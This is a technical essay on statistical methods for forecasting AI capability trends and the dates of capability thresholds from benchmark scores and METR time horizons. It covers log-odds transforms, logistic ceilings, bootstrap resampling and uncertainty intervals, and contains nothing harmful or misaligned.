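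Outside quantities can mislead too. Todd reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if each company's own rate stays constant. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second. The same can happen to an ability trend when a developer whose models improve faster takes the lead, so the forecaster should also fit each developer's models separately.

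If the slope ratio stays above 1 under every transform consistent with the data, both on separate suites and among models from a single developer, the forecaster can report an acceleration and give the range of ratios. If the ratios fall on both sides of 1, the forecaster should report that the models have improved but that the data do not show whether the pace has changed, and should use both a straight and a curved trend in the forecast.

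## Comparing forecasts from transformed and raw scores

A forecaster who distrusts transforms may prefer to fit a curve to the raw pass rates. If that curve is a logistic that levels off at 100 percent, this changes less than it seems to. A straight line in log-odds is ln(p/(1−p)) = a + bt, where t is the release date. Solving for p gives

p = 1/(1+e^(−(a+bt))),

which is the same logistic curve. Two forecasts of this kind can differ only in how they weight the scores and in whether the ceiling is free to fall below 100 percent.

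The weights differ because the logit stretches differences between high scores. When errors are measured in log-odds, a least-squares fit to raw percentages gives a model at 96 percent about 1/39 of the weight of a model at 60 percent. Weights based on sampling error give it about a sixth, and an unweighted line weights both models equally. The earlier 50-task example had pass rates of 60, 76, 88 and 96 percent. Its slope per six months is 0.92 with an unweighted line, 0.86 with sampling-error weights and 0.82 with a logistic curve fitted to the raw percentages. The unweighted line predicts a 99 percent pass rate 10 months after the last model, and the logistic curve predicts it after 13 months.

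### Where the curves part

The choice of ceiling usually affects the forecast more than the choice of weights. Suppose the best models of five successive half-years score 31, 40, 50, 60 and 69 percent. A straight line through the raw scores, a straight line through their log-odds and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 90 percent all pass within 0.6 points of every score. On a suite of 100 tasks, the last score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so these data cannot distinguish the three fits.

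| Months after the last model | Raw straight line (%) | Log-odds line (%) | Logistic with 90 percent ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| 6 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 75.2 |
| 12 | 88.4 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| 18 | 98.0 | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| 24 | 107.6 | 91.7 | 85.7 |

The forecasts still differ by less than one standard error at six months, but by almost 15 points at 18 months. The three forecasts reach a score of 80 percent after 7, 9 and 12 months. The raw line reaches 95 percent after 16 months and the log-odds line after 32, while the third curve never reaches 95 percent.

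Past scores rarely show clearly which curve to use. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves with fitted ceilings to the record scores on five benchmarks. It compared them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The straight line had the best AIC on GSM8K and MATH, and an S-shaped curve had the best on the other three. Each benchmark had only 7 to 10 record scores, and on three of the five, all three fits were within 2.3 AIC units of one another. The standard correction for small samples increases the penalty for extra parameters, and the S-shaped curves have four parameters while the line has two. With that correction, the straight line would also have the best score on MMLU and HumanEval, even though it must eventually pass 100 percent.

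### What a fair comparison needs

A better test is to hide the later scores, forecast them and measure the errors. Both forecasts need the same cut-off date, or one would be based on more of the trend. They also need to cover the same models and suites, because a method that skips the hard cases will look more accurate. The analyst should refit a composite scale using only scores published before the cut-off, since later results change the estimated abilities of earlier models.

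Forecast errors must be compared on the same scale, and the choice of scale can change which forecaster does better. Suppose two new models score 60 and 98 percent. One forecaster predicted 60 and 90, and another predicted 50 and 98. The first has the smaller average error in percentage points, 4 against 5. The second has the smaller average error in log-odds, 0.20 against 0.85, because the first forecaster's prediction of 90 percent implied a failure rate five times too high for the stronger model. If the decision depends on how often a model still fails, the second forecaster was more useful.

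Rankings of probabilistic forecasts can reverse in the same way. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) compares two wind forecasts using the continuous ranked probability score, a common measure of accuracy. Cubing the forecast variable, as in converting wind speed to wind power, reversed their ranking. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, and stretching the scale changes both forecasts' scores by the same amount. On a 50-task suite, each forecaster can give a probability for every possible number of tasks passed, from 0 to 50. If one gave 10 percent to the actual number and the other gave 5 percent, the first scores better by ln 2, or 0.69, whichever scale was used to produce the forecasts.

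When each forecast is a single number, it should be the median. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, explains that medians and other quantiles remain correct when converted back from a transformed scale, while means become biased. For example, if the forecast log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the median pass rate is 95.3 percent but the mean is 93.1 percent. Comparing one method's median with another's mean would therefore show a gap of about two points even if the two methods' forecasts were identical.

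### Tests on hidden scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid about half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest. Their main method gives each model and each benchmark an average level, then adds a correction based on two underlying factors. The table shows the median error in percentage points from their validation round when only the transform changes. They converted every prediction back to the original scale before measuring its error.

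| Transform | Median error |
|---|---|
| Log-odds | 5.20 |
| Probit | 5.29 |
| Rank within the benchmark | 5.39 |
| None | 5.95 |
| Square root | 6.09 |

Log-odds reduced the error by about an eighth compared with raw scores. The probit did almost as well, and on the final test the two were practically tied at 4.6 points. The best method depended on the measure of error. Probit regressions had the lowest percentage error, but they made no prediction for up to a quarter of the hidden scores.

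Ranks beat raw scores and came close to log-odds, even though they contain no information about the distances between models. The advantage of log-odds in this test is therefore only weak evidence that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability. Most of the benefit may come from spreading out bunched scores.

Filling gaps in a table is also easier than forecasting, because the table contains other models from the same period. In a stricter test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only models released before each one, plus a few of the new model's own scores. The typical model's median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the known scores count as predictions with no error. The test used only log-odds and could not predict when a better model would arrive. Zeng and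 Papailiopoulos consider the compute-based approach of Ruan and colleagues better suited to predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies a similar design to combinations of models and scaffolds on 54 benchmark metrics. It predicts in log-odds and measures errors in raw scores, which puts its methods on a common scale. One benchmark's scores predicted another's to within 6.3 percentage points. But both prediction methods work in log-odds, so the result does not show how much the transform helped.

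Curves fitted to raw scores can also remain accurate for later models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of open models on six benchmarks. For each amount of training compute, they estimated the score that 98 percent of models should fall below. They fitted this boundary to one period's models and tested it on the next period's. A logistic curve with a ceiling estimated from the data did best on the later models. The share of those models below the curve differed from 98 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points. A separate constant for each band of compute fitted the earlier models more closely, but its average error on the later ones was 2.8 points.

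On four of the six benchmarks, the curve's error stayed within 2 points. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the boundary more often than they should have, because models trained with the same compute kept getting better. A ceiling fitted to past scores can therefore reflect the training methods of the time, and the suite may allow much higher scores. The test also did not require the curves to extrapolate beyond the amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered.

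### Forecasts that came in low

Ho and colleagues checked their scale by extending the frontier trend from the start of September 2024. The forecast was slightly too low for the following year's models. They deliberately chose the most pessimistic cut-off, just before reasoning models appeared, and every later record-setting model was a reasoning model. Testing several cut-offs chosen in advance would give a better estimate of the usual error. They did not run the same test with raw scores, so the result does not show which approach forecasts better.

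In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median year-end time horizon of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, this forecast also looked too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, though only four reliably, and Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. In November, METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, on a different suite. The January median was therefore too low, but the March guess may prove too high.

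The forecast depended heavily on the choice of past trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when it came out in November 2025. Doubling every seven months, METR's long-run rate, would give 18 hours by the end of 2026, while doubling every four months would give 48. Both forecasts are straight lines on the same logarithmic scale. Forecasting in raw scores would only have made the error look smaller. On METR's older suite, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points, so the gap between 24 and 40 hours is about 4 points.

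### Predicting time horizons from benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their composite scale predicts METR's time horizons better than single benchmarks do. They fit a straight line to convert ability into the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60 percent of the models with both measures, and checked it on the rest. R², the share of the variation in log horizons that the predictions account for, was 0.85. Using log-odds on GPQA Diamond instead gave 0.75, and the median over 18 single benchmarks was 0.62.

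These figures support combining benchmarks, but they don't show that log-odds beat raw scores, because the single-benchmark predictions used log-odds too. The samples were also small. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data, so Ho and colleagues could not test them. Six benchmarks beat the composite scale, but none had more than 13 models. One of the six, FrontierMath, reached an R² of 0.97 with only about ten models, about four of which were used to test the fitted line.

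The composite scale had about twice as many, which leaves roughly ten for the check. If we treat R² as a squared correlation, the 95 percent interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.49 to 0.96, and GPQA Diamond's 0.75 is well inside it. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative R² values, so predicting the average log horizon for every model would have worked better than their forecasts.

R² also depends on how varied the models are. If the typical error stayed the same but the log horizons were spread half as widely, an R² of 0.85 would fall to 0.40. A benchmark tested only on recent models can therefore look like a worse predictor than one tested on models from several years. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* cites METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as measures whose correlations are high partly because the models are varied. A fair comparison would test every predictor,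 including release date, on the same models.

The random split makes the test easier than a forecast, because the hidden models' release dates fall among those of the fitted models. Repeating the test with today's ECI would also be partly circular, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the benchmarks used to calculate the index.

### Matching the method to the question

When the best models score in the middle of a suite's range, a direct fit is usually enough to forecast the next score. The raw and log-odds lines will nearly agree for a few months, and the forecaster can report both. When the best models score near the top, a logistic curve with an audited ceiling is safer than a raw line or a logistic curve whose ceiling is estimated from the scores alone.

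If the suite has few scores, a forecaster can extrapolate general ability first and then convert it into an expected score. The reference page *Epoch AI* describes a logistic curve for each benchmark that converts the ECI into an expected score. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, and the best model has an ability of 160. The model's expected score is 27 percent. If the best ability rises by 14 points over the next year, the expected score rises to 60 percent. But if the skill that the benchmark tests lags 5 points behind general ability, the score will be only 48 percent. Ho and colleagues suggest extrapolating the benchmark directly when such differences between skills are a concern.

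A backtest on 38 language models tested a similar two-step method, with a general rating based on human judgments in place of the ECI. The researchers then used release dates to predict the rating, and the rating to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench.

Forecasting ability beyond a benchmark suite requires a scale linked to harder suites or longer tasks. A raw curve stops at its ceiling, while a log-odds line fitted to a single suite keeps rising without any harder tasks to support it. To forecast a capability threshold above everything in the suite, the forecaster has to either accept the assumptions of a composite index or a time horizon, or build harder tasks.

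Ranking models requires much less than forecasting does. If two models have taken the same suite under the same conditions, their raw scores are enough. If one score is missing, a prediction from other benchmarks can often fill the gap. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's tests, tables completed this way put 84 percent of pairs in the right order, and 92 percent of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart. Errors are most likely among closely matched models, which often include the leading ones.

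## Turning the trend into a threshold date with honest uncertainty

To get a date from a trend, the forecaster must place the capability threshold on the same ability scale and find when the trend line reaches it. Repeating this calculation many times, varying every uncertain input, gives a range of dates.

### Placing the threshold

A pass rate near 100 percent makes a poor threshold. In the earlier 50-task example, the weighted log-odds line reaches 95 percent at about the date of the fourth model, 99 percent 12 months after that date and 99.9 percent 28 months after it. Raising the threshold by less than five percentage points therefore moves the date by more than two years. The suite also could not confirm that a model had crossed 99 or 99.9 percent, because no score between 98 and 100 percent is possible on 50 tasks. If 1 percent of the tasks in a larger suite were broken, no finite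 ability would reach 99 percent.

Requiring moderate success on harder tasks is safer. A threshold of 50 percent success on tasks of a known difficulty lies at that difficulty on the Rasch scale, and a threshold of 80 percent lies 1.39 units higher.

The wording must also make clear what the percentage refers to. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, assumes steady exponential growth and projects that models will reach 80 percent success on month-long tasks in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty for its length, but not until October 2030 for a task picked at random. The second date is later because the hardest tasks pull the average success rate down. The size of this gap is disputed, as a statistician who works with METR ran a similar analysis on randomly picked tasks and got much longer 80 percent horizons.

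A description of harm has no position on the scale until someone chooses tasks to represent it, and people can disagree about whether a model already fits the description. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety framework, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already.

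A threshold such as "a month of work" has to specify whose work it means. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. METR's task times come from people with little background knowledge, so a month of an insider's work could count as 5 to 18 months on METR's scale, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings.

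Cotra suggests that most projects lasting many months are bundles of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and a threshold of a full work-month would be about one doubling too high. Cotra doubts that it is entirely true, since dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months. A forecaster can ask several people to set the threshold independently and treat the spread of their answers as part of the uncertainty.

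### Solving for the date

Let the trend line be θ = a + bt, where t is the number of months since a chosen starting date, a is the ability on that date and b is the monthly gain. If θ* is the threshold, the line reaches it when a + bt = θ*, so the crossing date is

t* = (θ*−a)/b.

For time horizons, ability is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. The numerator is then the number of doublings remaining, and 1/b is the doubling time.

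METR's original study counts a work-month as 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so 3.8 doublings remained. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach a work-month 15 months later, in May 2027. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the model's 95 percent interval and for METR's long-run doubling time of seven months.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 4 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
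|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 20 | 35 |
| 12 hours | 15 | 27 |
| 66 hours | 5 | 9 |

Faisal reports that METR's newest figures are a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Reaching the threshold from 40 hours takes 2.1 doublings, or 7.4 months. Astra was released in September 2026, so the crossing comes in April 2027, only a month earlier than the date calculated from Opus 4.6. The agreement is reassuring, but METR measured the two models on different suites, and the human times in the newer suite are mostly estimates. The new figure also makes the 66-hour end of the old interval unlikely, because a 66-hour horizon in February would have put the crossing in July 2026.

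METR originally forecast that the same threshold would be crossed between late 2028 and early 2031. The best horizon was then about 50 minutes, so 7.6 doublings remained, and each extra month of doubling time delayed the crossing by 7.6 months. From a horizon of 40 hours, each extra month delays the crossing by only 2.1 months. As the threshold gets closer, the forecast date therefore depends less on the slope and more on the current level.

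The starting ability should come from the fitted line rather than the newest model's measurement, so that one model that is unusually strong or scored well by luck doesn't shift the whole forecast. The exception is when there is good reason to think the trend itself has jumped.

### Dividing by an uncertain slope

Suppose the best estimate of the slope is three doublings a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.04 to 4.96. If the threshold is 3.8 doublings away, the central estimate puts the crossing 15 months out, the fast end of the interval puts it at 9 months, and the slow end at 44. The time to the crossing is the number of remaining doublings divided by the slope, so even with a symmetric interval for the slope, a slow trend delays the crossing by much more than an equally unlikely fast trend brings it forward.

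A common shortcut is to calculate one standard error for the date and add and subtract 1.96 times its value. This forces the interval to be symmetric. Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, instead checks each possible date t and keeps it if the line could plausibly be at the threshold on that date. The condition is

(a + bt − θ*)² ≤ z²(V_a + 2tV_ab + t²V_b).

V_a and V_b are the squared standard errors of a and b, V_ab is their covariance, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The left side is the squared distance between the line and the threshold at date t. The right side is the largest squared distance that the errors in the line can reasonably explain.

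In the 50-task example, the slope is 0.86 log-odds per six months with a standard error of 0.20, and the line reaches a 99 percent pass rate 12 months after the last model. The shortcut gives an interval from 0 to 23 months, while Fieller's method gives 4 to 33. If the slope were less than 1.96 standard errors above zero, Fieller's interval would rightly have no finite upper end, because the data would not rule out a flat trend that never reaches the threshold.

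Errors in the level can skew the range the other way. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is 2.5 doublings above 12 hours, and the lower end is 1.2 doublings below. At a fixed four-month doubling time, the range therefore extends from 10 months before the central date to 5 months after it. A forecast needs to combine both kinds of error.

### Resampling all the models together

The bootstrap can combine these sources of uncertainty. It creates many artificial datasets by drawing from the real one at random, with replacement, and finds a crossing date for each. According to Barry's note for METR (2026), METR draws its tasks separately for each model. That is suitable for one model's interval but wrong for a trend, because all the models were tested on the same suite. If the suite's long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, the horizons of all the strong models will be too long.

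An invented example shows the effect. Five models are released six months apart, and their horizons double every four months. Each horizon estimate has its own error with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings. The suite adds an error that is the same for all five models and has a standard deviation of one doubling. The table gives the approximate standard error of the crossing date.

| Treatment of the error from the suite | Threshold 15 months away | Threshold reached at the last model |
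|---|---|---|
| Drawn separately for each model | 6.2 months | 3.2 months |
| Drawn once for all models, threshold fixed independently | 4.4 months | 4.1 months |
| Drawn once for all models, threshold defined by the same tasks | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |

Drawing the errors separately treats one shared error as five unrelated ones. Unrelated errors tilt the line, which overstates the uncertainty in its slope, and partly cancel in the average, which understates the uncertainty in its level. The slope effect is larger for the distant threshold, and the level effect is larger for the near one. In the last row, the shared error moves the line and the threshold together, so it cancels out.

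Errors in item difficulties, human times, ceilings and links between suites all need this joint treatment. One run of the bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw task families, then tasks within them, and use the same drawn tasks for every model. Then draw from each model's attempts at those tasks.
2. Draw a plausible ceiling for the suite, a plausible human time for each task if the scale uses them, and plausible values for any links between suites.
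3. Refit the models' abilities and the trend line.
4. Draw a position for the threshold from the range of plausible positions, then solve for the crossing date.
5. If the line is flat or falling and still below the threshold, record "never" instead of discarding the run.

The median crossing date over several thousand runs is the central forecast, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90 percent range. The share of runs that cross the threshold before today is the probability that models have already crossed it. The mean date is a poor summary because a few runs with nearly flat slopes can push it decades into the future.

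The first model to cross the threshold may also be well above the trend line, as Claude Fable 5.2 was on the ECI. A forecaster who wants to predict that model's release date, rather than the date when the trend crosses the threshold, should also add the usual scatter of record-setting models around the trend line to each run.

### From an index score to a length of task

A composite index needs one more step before anyone can read its forecast in hours. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation

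horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is a model's ability on their original scale. A known model shows which unit the result is in. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, which gives 181. METR measured its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so the unit must be minutes.

Published ECI scores must first be converted back to the original ability scale, where one unit equals about 24 ECI points. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5 and corresponds to an ability of 3.32. The equation then gives a horizon of 36 hours, close to METR's figure of about 40. A later three-point revision of Astra's score, to 169, lengthens the converted horizon by more than half, to 57 hours.

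Ho and colleagues used the equation to forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The table shows this forecast recalculated from GPT-5's ability and three years of growth, using the central slope and each end of the slope's interval.

| Slope, units a year | Ability | Horizon in hours | Weeks of 168 hours | Weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
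| 0.45 | 4.00 | 440 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 4.30 | 1,330 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 0.67 | 4.66 | 5,020 | 30 | 125 |

The ends of the published interval match only if a week is counted as 168 hours, including nights and weekends. METR's human times are working hours, so a reader who takes "17 weeks" to mean about four months on the job will underestimate the forecast about fourfold. The central value does not match, since a slope of 0.55 gives about 8 weeks, and reaching 17 weeks would require an ability of 4.5. Ho and colleagues round the forecast ability to 4.4, which still gives only 11 weeks.

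The match at both ends also shows that the interval covers only the uncertainty in the slope and treats GPT-5's ability and both numbers in the equation as exact. If 3.69 were 10 percent too high or too low and the curve still passed through the same value for GPT-5, the forecast would change by a factor of 1.8. The forecast also assumes the equation holds for tasks hundreds of times longer than those GPT-5 could do.

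The paper also gives inconsistent doubling times, about 5 months in the main text and about 4 in a footnote. The equation supports the footnote, since ability growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it every 4.1 months. A doubling time of 5 months would match a slope of 0.45, the bottom of the interval. Over three years, the horizon grows about 440-fold at the faster rate and 147-fold at the slower one.

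The same equation gives a date for the work-month threshold. A horizon of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, corresponds to an ability of 3.74, which is 1.09 units above GPT-5. At 0.55 units a year, models reach that ability about two years after GPT-5's release, around the start of August 2027. The slope interval gives a range from March 2027 to January 2028. Over the same slopes, the forecast horizon for October 2028 varied more than elevenfold, but the crossing date varies by only about ten months because the horizon grows exponentially, and fast enough that a large difference in horizon corresponds to a small difference in time.

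### Combining dates from several curves

The work-month date is May 2027 from Opus 4.6, April 2027 from GPT-6 Astra and August 2027 from the index. All three rely on METR's horizons, so averaging them and shrinking the error as if they were independent measurements would be a mistake. In a comment at Transformer, an AI newsletter, a critic of METR's chart makes a similar point about time horizons from other benchmarks, arguing that their agreement may reflect shared errors. Many of those benchmarks also use guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and developers train their models heavily for all of them.

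Different curves fitted to the same data are competing explanations, and at most one is right. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data fitted four curves that describe the past about equally well. The table shows when three of them reach a 50 percent horizon of one month. The fourth levels off and almost never reaches that horizon.

| Trend in ability | Mean crossing date | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
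| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |

Averaging the dates from the three curves as if they were independent would give March 2028, with an interval of roughly five months either side. A mixture reflects the uncertainty better: the forecaster gives each curve a weight and draws dates from each in proportion. With equal weights, the 95 percent interval runs from about April 2027 to March 2029. If the levelling curve gets a weight of 10 percent, nearly 10 percent of the draws never reach the threshold, so the 95th percentile has no date. METR advises against fitting such a curve to its horizons, because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the data could move the predicted limit enormously.

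These dates are later than the work-month dates partly because the reanalysis seems to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. Its straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that rate, starting from five hours in November 2025, models would reach a work month of 167 hours in September 2027 and 730 hours in June 2028. A forecaster can combine dates only if they refer to the same threshold. The reanalysis also acknowledges that its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as known.

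Some measures of ability are too different for their threshold dates to be averaged. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. Under that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50 percent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The mixture should also allow the pace to change after the last data point. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months immediately after Astra, the work-month crossing would move from April to November 2027. Mowshowitz, by contrast, highlights METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. If the doubling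 time halved to 1.8 months, the crossing would come less than four months after Astra's release.

### What to tell a decision-maker

A range of dates is more useful than a single date, and the most useful addition is a list of what would change the forecast. The table starts from the April 2027 forecast and changes one assumption at a time, with a doubling time of 3.6 months unless stated otherwise.

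| Changed assumption | Shift in the crossing date |
|---|---|
| Astra's true horizon is 80 hours | 3.6 months earlier |
| Astra's true horizon is 20 hours | 3.6 months later |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 7 months later |
| Threshold requires 80 percent success | 8 months later |
| Threshold is a month of an insider's time | 8 to 15 months later |
| Threshold requires 80 percent success on developers' real tasks | 27 to 28 months later |

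The fourth row uses METR's original finding that 80 percent horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50 percent ones. The last row also uses a comparison from Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80 percent success, horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or another 18 months, if horizons on real tasks grow equally fast. Naam argues that they grow more slowly, which would lengthen the delay.

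Part of the gap may be an artefact of impossible tasks, which Naam discusses in a reply to critics. If 15 percent of the tasks that employees hand over cannot be done, a model has to solve 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. In log-odds, going from 80 to 94 percent is as big a step as going from 50 to 80, so by METR's original ratio the impossible tasks would make the 80 percent horizon about five times shorter. A forecaster should find out how many of the internal tasks are feasible before treating the full 33-fold gap as a difference in ability. In this example, the remaining gap of nearly sevenfold would still delay the crossing by about ten months, a bigger shift than doubling or halving Astra's horizon would cause.

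The decision-maker also needs the probability that models have already crossed the 167-hour threshold. By December 2026, three months after Astra's release, the trend implies a horizon of about 71 hours. If the 95 percent interval extends a factor of two either way, which Barry describes as common for METR's horizons, the chance that the true value exceeds 167 hours is about 1 percent. If it extends upwards as far as Opus 4.6's interval did, the chance is about 16 percent. Neither figure includes uncertainty in the trend since September.

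They also describe only released models. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, but a safety threshold can apply to a model still in development. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" hacking threshold in early August, weeks before the release. A forecaster interested in internal models should subtract the developer's usual delay between developing a model and releasing it from the date.

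Forecast scores need ranges too, and a symmetric range in log-odds becomes lopsided in percentages. If the forecast log-odds are 3 with a standard error of 0.8, the central pass rate is 95.3 percent and the 95 percent interval runs from 80.7 to 99.0 percent. Writing this as "95 percent, plus or minus 9" would allow scores above 100 percent and leave out the lowest plausible ones. Calculating the ends of the range on the ability scale and converting each one separately avoids both problems.

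A forecaster could report a central date of April 2027, with a range from January 2027 to June 2028, for when a model reaches 50 percent success on METR-style tasks that take a person a work-month. The early end assumes that Astra's true horizon is 80 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and the late end assumes 20 hours and seven months. The forecaster would also give a chance of roughly 1 to 16 percent that the best public model had crossed the threshold by December 2026, and warn that the choice between benchmark tasks and real work could move the date by more than all the measurement errors combined.
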